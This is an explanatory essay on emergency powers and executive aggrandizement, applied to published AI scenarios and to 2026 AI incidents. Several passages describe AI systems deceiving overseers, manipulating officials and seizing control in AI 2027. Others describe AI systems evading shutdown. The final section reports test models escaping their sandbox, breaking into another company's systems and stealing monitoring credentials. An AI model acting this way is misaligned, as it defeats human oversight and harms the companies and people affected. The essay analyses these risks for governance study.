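# Emergency powers and executive aggrandizement in AI crisis scenarios

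## What emergency rule and executive aggrandizement are

Emergency rule is government by powers that exist only for use in a crisis. Democracies and dictatorships both resort to it in wars, epidemics, floods, riots and financial panics. Executive aggrandizement is a slower process in which an elected leader takes a series of steps, usually legal ones, to weaken the courts, legislatures and other bodies that could check the leader. Either can happen without the other. In some scenarios about advanced AI, emergency rule comes first and aggrandizement follows, when the government keeps the emergency powers it took on in a crisis involving AI. A *branch* is a point where a scenario can go different ways, together with the path that follows.

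An invented case illustrates the remaining terms. One Monday in March, an AI system that manages traffic on a country's main payment network begins rejecting valid transfers, and by evening the network is down. Shops take only cash. Nobody can tell whether the system has malfunctioned, been attacked, or started doing something its operators never intended. On Wednesday the prime minister declares an emergency, caps cash withdrawals, orders two data centres to shut down and bans gatherings outside banks. Engineers restore the network eleven days later. The following March, the declaration is still in force, and the government has used it to demand the internal records of every large AI company in the country.

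The network breakdown is the *trigger*, the event or condition that a government cites as its reason for using emergency powers. The *state of emergency*, which began only on the Wednesday, is a legal condition in which the government holds powers it lacks in normal times. Only an authorized body can declare it. It is separate from the crisis itself, and here the two overlapped for eleven days before the crisis ended and the state of emergency continued.

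*Emergency powers* are the exceptional powers themselves, such as the cap on withdrawals, the shutdown orders and the ban on gatherings. They can come from a constitution, a statute or a leader's claim to inherent authority. In *Executives in Crisis*, the legal scholar Brandon Johnson (2020) distinguishes explicit constitutional powers, granted by a clause written for emergencies, from implicit ones, which a leader finds in vague language that applies at all times. Article 48 of Germany's Weimar Constitution was explicit, while American presidents have found implicit powers in their role as commander in chief. An explicit clause usually comes with safeguards, but if those fail, the executive can suspend constitutional protections outright. Implicit powers never formally suspend anything, but their limits are unclear, and executive power may grow a little with each crisis. Johnson prefers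 the implicit, American arrangement, provided that presidents respect informal restraints. However, he chose Weimar Germany, de Gaulle's France and Indira Gandhi's India partly because emergency rule had turned dictatorial there, at least for a time, so his comparison can't show how often explicit clauses end badly.

### Aggrandizement, coups and bigger government

On the facts so far, the invented prime minister has not engaged in executive aggrandizement. In *On Democratic Backsliding*, the political scientist Nancy Bermeo (2016) uses the term for cases in which "elected executives weaken checks on executive power one by one", through institutional changes that make it harder for opponents to challenge what the executive wants. The changes go through legal channels, either a vote or a lawful decree by a freely elected official, so the leader can present them as the product of a democratic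 mandate. An emergency that lasts a year is a bad sign, but nothing in the story indicates that the government has changed the courts, the parliament or the electoral rules. Executive aggrandizement would begin if the government used the emergency to let the justice minister choose the judges who hear challenges to the emergency.

A coup, in Bermeo's usage, is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other state elites to oust a sitting executive. Aggrandizement leaves the same person in office and takes longer. An executive coup, or self-coup, is closer to aggrandizement. In it, a freely elected leader suspends the constitution outright and amasses power all at once, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Bermeo counts five executive coups in the 1990s, but between 2000 and 2013 only one democracy, Niger, had one. Meanwhile, aggrandizement was becoming more common. Coups and aggrandizement are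 both forms of *autocratization*, a decline in a country's measured level of democracy from any cause.

Ordinary growth of government is different from emergency rule and executive aggrandizement. A state can hire more people, raise more tax and regulate more industries while everyone who could overrule the executive keeps the ability to do so. An AI inspectorate with five thousand staff would make the invented country's government bigger, but it would not be aggrandizement if the courts could overturn its orders and the parliament had to approve its budget. A one-line amendment that lets the prime minister appoint the electoral commission would be aggrandizement, even though it costs almost nothing.

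Real cases are often hard to classify. Bermeo grants that established democracies change their electoral and media laws all the time, that a bad purpose is often hard to prove, and that some of the institutions under attack were not very democratic themselves. An observer can use the definition to ask who could still overrule the executive once a new law is in force, but often needs to see several changes in the same direction before calling them aggrandizement.

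### Rome, Schmitt and Rossiter

The Roman Republic had an emergency office called the dictatorship. When a war or an internal disturbance was too much for the two consuls who normally governed, the Senate asked one of them to name a dictator, who outranked the other magistrates. The dictator had a stated task and at most six months to do it, and by custom he was expected to resign sooner if he finished early. In a popular Roman story, Cincinnatus left his farm in 458 BC, defeated the Aequi and resigned on the sixteenth day. The office was revived in a very different form in the Republic's last decades. Sulla became dictator in 82 BC with no time limit and a commission to write laws and reorder the state, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

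Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi Party, built a theory on that contrast in *Die Diktatur* (1921). Schmitt's commissarial dictator acts under a commission from the existing constitution and suspends parts of it in order to save it. A sovereign dictator aims to replace the constitution and claims to act for the people's power to make a new one. Both may arrest people, requisition property and close newspapers, but they differ in the source of their authority and in what they mean to leave behind. The distinction is hard to apply when it matters most, because a leader who plans to replace the constitution has good reason to claim to be saving it. Resignation does not show which kind a dictator was either, since Sulla gave up the dictatorship only after rewriting much of the constitution.

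Clinton Rossiter, an American political scientist, wanted democracies to have the restoring kind of emergency rule available. Writing just after the Second World War, he questioned whether a constitutional democracy could survive without a properly structured emergency system, which, as Johnson recounts, he called "constitutional dictatorship". His 1948 book of that title sets out eleven conditions for it.

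- At the start, the emergency regime must be necessary to preserve the state and its constitutional order. Somebody other than the person who will hold the power must decide to create it, and provision for ending it must exist from the outset.
- While it runs, every measure needs a legal basis, goes no further than the crisis demands and has no permanent effect. The people in charge must represent all the groups that want to defend the existing order, and must answer for what they do.
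- At the end, the decision again belongs to somebody other than the holder. The regime may not outlast the crisis, and the return to earlier conditions must be as complete as possible.

Outsiders can check most of Rossiter's conditions without knowing a leader's intentions, which is an advantage over Schmitt's distinction. The hypothetical prime minister declared the emergency, decides whether it continues, and has kept it going for most of a year after the network came back. This breaks the conditions on who starts an emergency, who ends it and how long it lasts, whatever the prime minister intends.

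### How a declaration works in the United States

American law also breaks the condition on who starts an emergency, because the president both declares a national emergency and receives the powers. Those powers come mainly from Congress. Elizabeth Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, points out that the Constitution gives the president no express emergency powers, so Congress has passed statutes in advance that a president can activate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers*, the only constitutional provision that can be suspended in an emergency is habeas corpus, the right to have a court examine a detention. Courts can also review what a president does with emergency powers.

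The National Emergencies Act of 1976 governs the most far-reaching of the dormant statutes. Under the text in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the president must declare an emergency and specify the provisions of law that the government will act under before anyone may exercise a statutory emergency power. The president can specify them in the declaration or in later executive orders, which go into the Federal Register (the government's official journal) and to Congress. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it.

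The Brennan Center, the legal institute where Goitein works, counts 137 statutory provisions that an emergency declaration can make available. An older Brennan Center guide listed 123, plus 13 that require Congress to declare the emergency. Many are narrow, but those that worry Goitein include powers to shut down or take over communications facilities, freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval and control domestic transport.

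Most of the declarations before 2019 relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). The U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* chapter lets the president block, regulate or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, once the president has declared an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The foreign-origin requirement would matter a good deal in an AI crisis. IEEPA would not apply if a domestic bank's AI system brought down the payment network because of an internal fault, but it could apply if the president concluded that a foreign state had tampered with the system.

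A valid emergency declaration does not expand the powers that statutes grant. In 2025, President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs under IEEPA. *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs* (Hickey, 2026) reports that the Court held 6–3 on 20 February 2026 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Trump also spoke of declaring a national emergency to keep control of the police in Washington, D.C., beyond a 30-day legal limit. Goitein notes that none of the 137 emergency provisions gives a president any authority over that force.

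The president has much more freedom in deciding whether to declare an emergency, since the 1976 Act does not define one. According to Goitein, the 2019 declaration to fund a wall on the southern border was the first under the Act whose express purpose was to get around Congress in a policy dispute, and Trump declared nine more emergencies in the first eight months of his second term. Goitein, a sharp critic of these declarations, considers President Biden's 2022 attempt to cancel student debt under an emergency statute a similar move. The Supreme Court also blocked that attempt.

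Counting declarations will also miss some uses of emergency power. The Insurrection Act lets presidents send troops to quell unrest at home, and the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 lets them detain and deport people from enemy nations in wartime. Neither law requires a declaration of emergency. Presidents have at times also claimed inherent constitutional powers that no statute grants.

### The definitions applied

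On 2 December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders said on the Senate floor that AI "is a national emergency" and demanded immediate action from Congress. News headlines said he had declared one. Gioino (2026) explained in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that the speech changed no law, because only the president can formally declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act and no vote followed. Sanders was asking for an ordinary bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, which would have to pass both chambers.

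Sanders's declaration therefore created no state of emergency and no emergency power, though it described dangers that a president might one day cite as a trigger. Curi (2026), who saw the prepared remarks in advance, reported in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* that they went beyond the economy to human survival and drew on warnings of extinction from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Sanders made a precautionary case for acting. He allowed that the experts' fears might prove misplaced, but said "I would rather be safe than sorry", as quoted in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026). Anyone scoring a forecast about whether the United States will declare an emergency over AI has to look for a presidential order or an act of Congress, rather than headlines like these.

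Canada's 2022 emergency had full legal effect but lasted only nine days. For about three weeks in January and February, protesters filled the centre of Ottawa, many of them in large trucks, and others blocked border crossings to the United States. On 14 February the government invoked the Emergencies Act for the first time since that law replaced the War Measures Act in 1988. This allowed the government to prohibit public assemblies, designate secure places and direct banks to freeze assets (Bronskill, 2026, *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal over use of Emergencies Act in 2022*). It revoked the declaration on 23 February.

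The argument over whether using the Act was lawful has lasted far longer. A mandatory commission of inquiry concluded in early 2023 that the government had met the very high legal standard. In January 2024 a Federal Court judge, Richard Mosley, found that there had been no national emergency to justify using the Act. The Federal Court of Appeal agreed with him in *2026 FCA 6* (2026). It found that the government had not shown good reason to think that the protests met the Act's definitions of a security threat and a national emergency, or that existing laws could not cope with them. *Not Such an Emergency*, a legal commentary on the ruling from Administrative Law Matters, notes that the authorities had cleared protests elsewhere in Canada under existing law, and calls the Ottawa protest a local affair.

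The appeal court also found two breaches of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The regulations infringed freedom of expression by making it a crime to take part in the protests, even for people who were not breaching the peace. The order to the banks infringed the right against unreasonable search by making them disclose, without a warrant, property they had "reason to believe" belonged to people on the government's list. Bronskill reports that the Supreme Court of Canada agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the government's appeal.

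Whether an emergency declaration is lawful is evidently a separate question from whether it ends. Canada's ended after nine days, and two courts have held that it was unlawful. Lawfulness depends partly on how the statute is drafted. Canada's parliament wrote narrow definitions into the Emergencies Act in reaction to abuses under the War Measures Act, and the judges could test the government's declaration against them. An American court reviewing a declaration under the 1976 Act would have much less statutory guidance.

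Aggrandizement can also go far without an emergency. In Bermeo's account of Turkey, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party won a resounding election victory in 2002 and then acted through legislation. A revised penal code in 2004 exposed journalists to prosecution for discussing subjects the authorities deemed controversial. Constitutional amendments that voters approved in a 2010 referendum let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law let the justice minister appoint members of the council that oversees judges, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts.

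Ecuador's president Rafael Correa relied even more on the ballot. In 2007, 82 percent of voters backed a constitutional assembly. Correa then persuaded the assembly to send the sitting Congress into permanent recess and take over its legislative work. New rules on party licensing, district boundaries and seat allocation followed. By 2013 Correa's party held 73 percent of the seats, enough to amend the constitution alone, and in December 2015 the legislature voted to abolish presidential term limits.

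Turkey's government declared a state of emergency after a failed coup in July 2016. According to Johnson, more than 130,000 people were fired or suspended in response to the coup attempt, and another 45,000 were arrested. In April 2017 a referendum gave the president, among other things, sole authority to declare states of emergency. By then a decade of legislation had already weakened the courts that might have objected. This gives forecasters a reason to examine how strong a country's checks on executive power are before a crisis begins.

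### Full return, residue and consolidation

In a *full return*, the powers lapse and the earlier limits on government come back. Canada is close to a pure example, although a Supreme Court ruling in the government's favour would make the Act easier to use next time.

*Residue* is whatever powers, agencies or precedents from an emergency remain after it ends. If the invented prime minister lifts the declaration, and parliament then passes a permanent law that opens AI companies' records to a ministry, that law is residue. It may still be a good law, because the term describes only where a power came from.

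In *consolidation*, the executive uses the emergency to do lasting damage to the institutions that could end it. For instance, a prime minister might postpone an election under an emergency decree, or replace the judges due to rule on the decree.

Whether leftover emergency powers count as residue or consolidation depends on whether courts and voters can still check the government, not on how much power remains. A large new surveillance agency is residue as long as courts can restrain it and voters can remove the government that runs it, but even a small change in who appoints the electoral commission may be enough for consolidation. Some cases will be borderline, especially when the government could later use a leftover power, such as access to private messages, against judges or opposition politicians but has not yet done so.

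A year after the payment failure, the invented country does not yet fit any of these categories. Its emergency declaration is still in force, and its parliament and courts can still end it. If the courts strike the declaration down and the prime minister complies, the likely result is full return or residue. If the prime minister ignores the ruling, the country is closer to what Bermeo would call an executive coup.

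## Emergency rule in published AI scenarios

Governments in published AI scenarios take a great deal of power but seldom declare an emergency to get it. Instead, they amend a contract, invoke an industrial statute or nationalize a company, often before AI has done any visible harm. Looking for a formal state of emergency is therefore less useful than asking what alarms the government, which legal instrument it uses, who ends up with the power, and whether the story goes far enough to show them returning it.

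### Two forecasts from 2024

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay predicting that by 2027 or 2028 the American national security state would run the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can). He expected growing alarm in Washington about the systems and about China, rather than a disaster, to prompt this. The leading laboratories and cloud companies would join a government-led venture more or less voluntarily, in something like defence contracting, without the government seizing anything. He trusted an official chain of command, backed by the constitution, more than the board of a start-up. He wrote much more about how such a project would begin than about how it would end.

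*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) takes a disaster-planning approach. It presents three hypothetical scenarios and examines how well the federal government could detect and handle each.

One scenario that Wasil and colleagues consider is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. A company uses a new system to speed up its own research tenfold, and its staff gradually stop understanding the experiments. Wasil and colleagues want the government to halt development, secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system, which anyone could copy to obtain it) and call in experts within 48 hours of the warning signs. They think that over the following weeks to years, the United States "would likely nationalize AI development" and seek a treaty with China.

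In another story, a foreign state steals the weights. Nobody can recall them, so most of the useful measures come before the theft, such as locking down the data centre or moving the research into a national laboratory with military-grade security. In the remaining story, a company publishes a model's weights, and users strip out the safeguards and get help with biological weapons. The remedy is ordinary regulation, either a ban on some releases or a requirement that developers first show the risk is acceptable.

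The 48-hour halt is the part closest to emergency rule, but Wasil and colleagues name no law that would authorize it. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act might cover a theft by a foreign state, but not a runaway research system at an American company. A president would have to find another statute or claim inherent authority to stop such a system.

Wasil and colleagues have the President and senior security advisers decide what happens after the first two days. They make ten recommendations, including staffed hotlines, resident inspectors and regular drills, but none deals with ending the emergency response. They do suggest that officials start working out how a national AI project would be governed. They also sketch a coup, but it is by a company's leaders against the government.

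### A takeover by contract

The best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), is much more detailed. It tells a mostly month-by-month story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. The story splits into two endings, and the government's powers grow a good deal before the split.

In February 2027 a staffer gives the President a memo listing options up to full nationalization. He decides against nationalizing OpenBrain and instead adds security requirements to its contract with the Pentagon. China then steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model, and the White House places military and intelligence personnel on the company's security team. By May the contract requires security clearances, and some staff lose their roles or their jobs, including foreigners, people with suspect political views and AI safety sympathizers.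 In August the government tightens export controls on chips and wiretaps OpenBrain employees. It also draws up a plan to take data centres from OpenBrain's American competitors under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence.

In "AI 2027", a whistleblower leaks a memo in October about Agent-4, an AI system that appears to be deceiving its overseers. Congress issues subpoenas, and a fifth of Americans call AI the country's most important problem. The administration responds by amending its contract with the system's developer to create an Oversight Committee of government officials and company leaders. The White House also considers replacing the company's chief executive, but backs off when employees protest.

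Nobody has declared an emergency by this point. A president might prefer the contract because it needs no declaration that a court could review, no annual renewal and no vote in Congress. But a contract binds only a company that signs it. OpenBrain has reasons to sign, since it depends on the executive branch for security and for protection from regulation.

Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a note that they expect little from Congress and the courts, which they consider too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed. Much of the plot depends on this assumption, for which they give no evidence. If Congress followed its October subpoenas with a funding condition or a statute, the story would go differently.

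The committee then votes 6–4 on whether to keep using Agent-4, and the two endings follow from the two possible results.

### The ending with no emergency

If the committee votes to carry on, the government does not invoke the Defense Production Act. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, which makes itself indispensable to officials through good advice and small favours. Politics becomes calmer and the economy booms. The government relaxes rules and sets up special economic zones where robot factories can skip the usual permits.

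In the race ending of "AI 2027", Agent-5 could plausibly stage an open coup in December 2027, and could worsen the existing disruption until it became an emergency that served as a pretext. It rejects this option and works through existing institutions because people could still shut it down. By 2030 it no longer needs their permission for anything, and a successor system kills almost everyone.

In this ending of the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, checks on power fail completely even though no one has suspended a right or postponed a vote. The ending illustrates the risk of treating emergency powers as the main warning sign, since a forecaster who tracked only emergency declarations would record nothing unusual in three years.

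### The ending with the Defense Production Act

If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 off and builds a less capable but more transparent system. The company loses its lead over China as a result. In November 2027, fear of losing the race finally leads the President to use the Defense Production Act to close the AGI projects of OpenBrain's five largest American competitors and sell the company most of their computing power. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing rises from 20 to 50 percent.

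This is *mobilization*, government direction of private industry towards a national goal. It goes smoothly because the competitors' leaders have agreed to it in return for places in the merged project. They file no lawsuits and accept token payments. In the August planning scene, Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledged that doing the same thing against the companies' will would be "a huge political and legal nightmare". Because no one sues, the scenario gives little indication of whether courts would uphold this use of the Act.

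The committee now consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. All of them must approve any change to the document that sets out the AI's goals and rules. Each member can read the logs of the others' conversations with the most powerful models, which makes it hard to plot with an AI's help. These checks are serious, but they protect committee members from one another and give no role to voters, judges or legislators.

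Kokotajlo and colleagues also imagine how members might persuade themselves to go further. One tells himself that the group must act before the President makes the AIs personally loyal to himself. The President thinks it crazy that an unelected chief executive holds so much power, and plans to begin with an executive order "to reassert democratic authority" and sort out the long term later. Each has a decent argument for moving first, but nobody acts, partly because the plotters fear betrayal and partly because the new AI's reasoning is readable enough to expose a hidden loyalty.

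The 2028 election comes closest to testing whether the committee's power can be taken away. The committee could give one side the best campaign adviser in the world, but it gives both major parties equal access, partly out of idealism and partly for fear of whistleblowers. When the opposition candidate demands that Congress control the AI, the Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow because the situation is changing so fast. The Vice President wins. By 2029 the government runs a superintelligent surveillance system, used mostly against real crime, and no one in the narrative has dissolved the committee or returned the computing power. A co-author of the scenario told Lawfare that the committee "ends up in control" because its members choose the AIs' goals.

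That outcome is closer to consolidation than to residue. No one has packed a court, and the election takes place on time, but it is fair only because enough committee members vote to keep it fair. An election that depends on the committee's consent can hardly restrain the committee. This route to consolidation would be hard to spot with the usual signs of executive aggrandizement, since every court and legislature keeps its powers on paper.

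Kokotajlo and colleagues call much of the scenario guesswork. They wrote the slowdown ending afterwards as a more hopeful path from the same premises, but they do not recommend that path. A long chain of specific events is very unlikely to happen as written, so the scenario is better evidence of how control could pass to a small group than of how likely that is.

### China, and a sequel

*AI 2027* also has a Chinese branch, which involves no emergency either. In mid-2026 the General Secretary, persuaded that China is falling behind, starts to nationalize AI research. Within about a year the best researchers work in a single collective led by DeepCent. The Party leadership holds the power and sets no limit on it. The scenario's clearest case of a government losing its AI powers comes in the slowdown ending, where the leadership's own AI systems overthrow it around 2030. They sabotage the suppression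 of pro-democracy protests, and a bloodless, drone-assisted coup leads to elections.

Kokotajlo's team published a follow-up, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in 2026. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in their notes to an interview with him, describe it as a proposal for managing the arrival of superintelligence, not a prediction. In the plan, the United States and China strike a verified deal, and the slower pace is meant to spread power widely and keep the process reversible, which it was not in the slowdown ending. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a related call for a "verified slowdown", in which companies would disclose everything except their model weights so that outsiders could check on them.

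Even the slow path includes a possible trigger for emergency rule. Only 8 percent of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the plan.

### Triggers without a response

In June 2026 the UK Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030*, which describes five contrasting futures. The office built them from six uncertainties, including how capable AI becomes, how controllable it is and how many jobs it displaces, scoring each from 1 to 5 and combining the scores. It gave the scenarios no probabilities. It also left out any policy response by the UK government so that departments could test their own plans against each future.

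The scenarios include many possible triggers for emergency rule, but they don't show how British ministers would react. In "Open Frontier", AI systems that have escaped their operators' control cause service outages and evade shutdown. "Transformation Economy" has unemployment at recession levels, large anti-AI protests and populist parties campaigning against the technology. "Take-Off" combines mass unemployment with an arms race as tense as the Cold War and a leaked memo about an AI that tried to copy itself to an outside server. The scenarios are meant to help British officials consider questions such as what a frightened cabinet would do in the first week, but officials have to work out the answers themselves.

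In "Take-Off", a scenario from the UK Government Office for Science, the leading American companies have merged into a public-private partnership that controls access to the best AI systems, and China has fully nationalized its AI sector. The US government gets the newest systems first. Its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, including Britain, get limited access some months later, and the public gets access some months after that. Rivalry prompts these measures, as it does when the Defense Production Act comes up in *AI 2027*, but "Take-Off" names no statute.

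Each scenario ends with an outlook to 2040. Where the outlooks mention American state control, it increases. The US government could restrict access further after "Take-Off" and could nationalize the country's leading companies after "Transformation Economy".

### Placing emergency rule on a grid

Hand-written scenarios tend to cluster around their writers' concerns. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) cites American disaster planning, where 12 of 15 official scenarios concerned terrorism and skewed the list of things to prepare for. The paper proposes choosing the dimensions first and then looking for a scenario to fit every combination.

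The scenarios cover four classes of crisis: loss of control, power concentration, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyberattacks. Each class is divided along three yes-or-no axes, which gives eight cells per class. When several published scenarios fit a cell, the most severe is used. The scenarios are chosen for variety rather than likelihood.

For power concentration the axes are these:

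- Intent: does some actor deliberately aim at the outcome?
- Legitimacy: does the actor have authority to use the capability for this purpose?
- Autonomy: does a human approve the decisive action, or does an AI system carry it out alone?

The table below applies those axes to emergency rule. Its illustrative examples do not come from the library that Mengesha and colleagues assembled.

| | A human approves the decisive action | An AI system acts alone |
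|---|---|---|
| Unintended, legitimate | A lawful emergency that officials mean to end, but that leaves power in fewer hands | Lawful emergency orders that software enforces without case-by-case approval |
| Intended, legitimate | A leader uses valid emergency decrees to weaken the courts | A leader lawfully gives an AI system control of a function that courts or officials used to check |
| Unintended, illegitimate | Officials exceed an emergency statute in good faith | An enforcement system goes beyond what the law allows, and no one meant it to |
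| Intended, illegitimate | An executive coup, or open defiance of a court ruling | A leader's AI systems suppress opponents without legal authority |

Ordinary lawful emergency rule belongs in the top left cell. It can move down a row if the leader's purpose changes, even if the law does not, and outsiders may not notice for some time.

Legitimacy is also hard to judge at the time of the decision. Canada's courts have not yet settled whether the government had legal authority for its 2022 emergency. President Trump's tariffs showed that a valid emergency declaration is not enough to establish legitimacy, because the legitimacy axis concerns authority for the particular purpose.

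Mengesha and colleagues define six axes across their four classes, but none measures how long an actor keeps the power, so a nine-day emergency and a nine-year one can fall in the same cell. This may not matter much for their purpose, which is to work out what governments must be able to do in an acute crisis. Anyone who uses the grid to study emergency rule would want to add duration as an axis.

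### What governments could improvise

Mengesha and colleagues ask what a government would need to be able to do in each of their scenarios. They list 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as cutting off a deployed AI system. Raters then judge whether the scenario calls for the capability, how well it would work, what harm it would do, whether any substitute exists, and whether a competent government could develop it in time without advance preparation.

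The pilot found that the gap between what scenarios required and what a government could field without preparation was 62 percent for loss of control and 57 percent for power concentration, but 38 percent for biological crises and 36 percent for cyber crises. A plausible explanation, given in the pilot, is that existing institutions can handle part of a biological or cyber crisis, while few agencies have had to contain an AI model or verify what is running in a private data centre.

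Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves instead of using a panel of outside experts. They call the resulting numbers illustrative and say they do not hold them strongly.

A deeper problem with the 57 percent figure for power concentration is that it measures how hard the job would be for a government that wanted to do it. Raters decide when a capability comes into play by asking whether a good-faith government would know that it should act and agree to do so. But in half of the human-approved cells above, the government may be the one concentrating power on purpose, and would then not want to use the capability, however well prepared it was.

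If the finding survives a larger study, it supports writing narrow emergency powers in advance and suggests that some such powers are needed. A government with no specific tool for stopping a dangerous AI system is likely to use the broadest power available, and broad powers are harder to limit afterwards. Coordination helps in nearly every scenario, but coercive measures more often stop the crisis. When Mengesha and colleagues counted only measures that would change the course of the crisis, the general mobilization of institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios and cutting off deployed AI systems in 32 percent.

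None of the rated capabilities would be indispensable or decisive in "Winning the AGI Race", a power-concentration scenario. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that either their list is incomplete or crisis response cannot solve the problem. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* makes the second explanation plausible, because the crisis is over by the time the committee's control is obvious.

### Past the end of the crisis

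Only Kokotajlo and colleagues follow emergency powers for years after the crisis that produced them, and they do so as background to a story about superintelligence. Aschenbrenner concentrates on the takeover, as do Wasil and colleagues. The Government Office for Science looks ahead to 2040 but lists only possibilities. Mengesha and colleagues come close to the subject in their scale for side effects, whose worst rating covers harm that persists for years after a government withdraws a measure, but they include no procedure for withdrawing one.

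Published AI scenarios leave out the procedural middle of an emergency, when a deadline arrives, a court rules or a legislature votes on whether to renew. Real emergencies are full of such moments, and forecasters will have to estimate the odds of full return, residue or consolidation from history.

| Scenario | What alarms the government | Power used | Who holds it | What happens to it afterwards |
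|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's project (2024) | AI progress and rivalry with China | Contracts and a joint venture | National security officials, with the companies | Little discussion |
| Wasil and colleagues, loss of control | Signs of runaway AI research | A halt within 48 hours, then probable nationalization; no statute named | The President and security advisers | No stand-down plan |
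| Kokotajlo and colleagues, race ending | A leaked memo about a deceptive AI | An amended defence contract | The Oversight Committee, then the AI | The AI takes over |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, slowdown ending | The same memo, then fear of losing to China | The amended contract and the Defense Production Act | A committee of executives and officials, including the President | The committee stays in control after the 2028 election |
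| Government Office for Science, "Take-Off" | An arms race with China | A public-private partnership; no statute named | The US government and the merged companies | Access could become tighter still |
| Mengesha and colleagues, power-concentration class | Varies by cell | Varies by cell | Varies by cell | No axis for duration |

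## An AI incident as the trigger

For an AI incident to lead to an emergency order, someone has to notice that a system is misbehaving and work out whose it is. An official with legal authority then has to decide that the situation is an emergency and give a company an order it can carry out. Published scenarios mostly skip these steps, but two episodes in the summer of 2026 show how they can happen. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners' access to two of its Claude models. In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into another company's systems, and two days later members of Congress introduced a bill on emergency shutdowns.

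### Detection

OpenAI (2026) reported on 21 July that two of its models had got out of a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured how well the models could find and exploit security flaws, and they had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual reluctance to help with hacking, left off the filters it uses on public products, and closed the test environment off from nearly all of the internet. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

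Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. On-call staff at OpenAI traced it to the agents under test (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and decided that the test could continue. A month before the alert, another team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. OpenAI later conceded that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

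Even careful people can make this mistake, because people testing hacking ability expect to see hacking and can take a real escape for a good result. Monitoring tools can also be targets. In a related intrusion, OpenAI's agents got into the company's own internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from its security monitoring tool.

Hugging Face's security team, helped by its own AI agents, detected and stopped the activity on its servers. OpenAI's security team also noticed something odd internally. No government agency appears in OpenAI's account of the discovery. A government that depends on companies to notice incidents will tend to hear about them late and won't hear about those the companies fail to recognize.

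### Attribution

Hugging Face announced the intrusion in the week before OpenAI's disclosure. It knew that the intruder was an AI agent, but the public learned whose agent it was only after OpenAI investigated. Unless OpenAI had told them privately, officials who wanted to issue an order during those days would not have known whom to send it to.

They might also have blamed the wrong party. A fast and skilful intrusion by an unidentified agent looks much like the work of a hostile state. The models had also routed some of their activity through accounts on other companies' services, which could have led investigators to suspect bystanders. If the president had blamed a foreign power, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act might have become available. That justification would have failed once the culprit turned out to be an American laboratory, but the government would already have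 been using the powers by then.

The company under suspicion usually holds the best evidence. OpenAI picked its own outside reviewers, though they are serious ones. It brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings and asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, spoke with OpenAI employees after the announcement, according to a news report reprinted by the Office of Ted Lieu. In late August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, the first use of legal compulsion that Axios reports.

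### Decision and command

The July incident did not test whether a government could order a shutdown, because OpenAI itself deactivated the research prototype. The Anthropic case in June came much closer to testing this.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter placing its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the department acted after another company claimed it could jailbreak Mythos (bypass its safeguards). The administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release but failed to persuade it. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

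Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) recounts that Anthropic disputed the danger and considered the weaknesses minor and common to other companies' models. The government's decision that the matter was urgent therefore rested on a third party's contested claim. Outsiders could not examine that decision because the government published neither the order nor its reasons.

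The order covered only foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying. An official who drafts a partial restriction may not know whether the company can apply it only to the users it covers.

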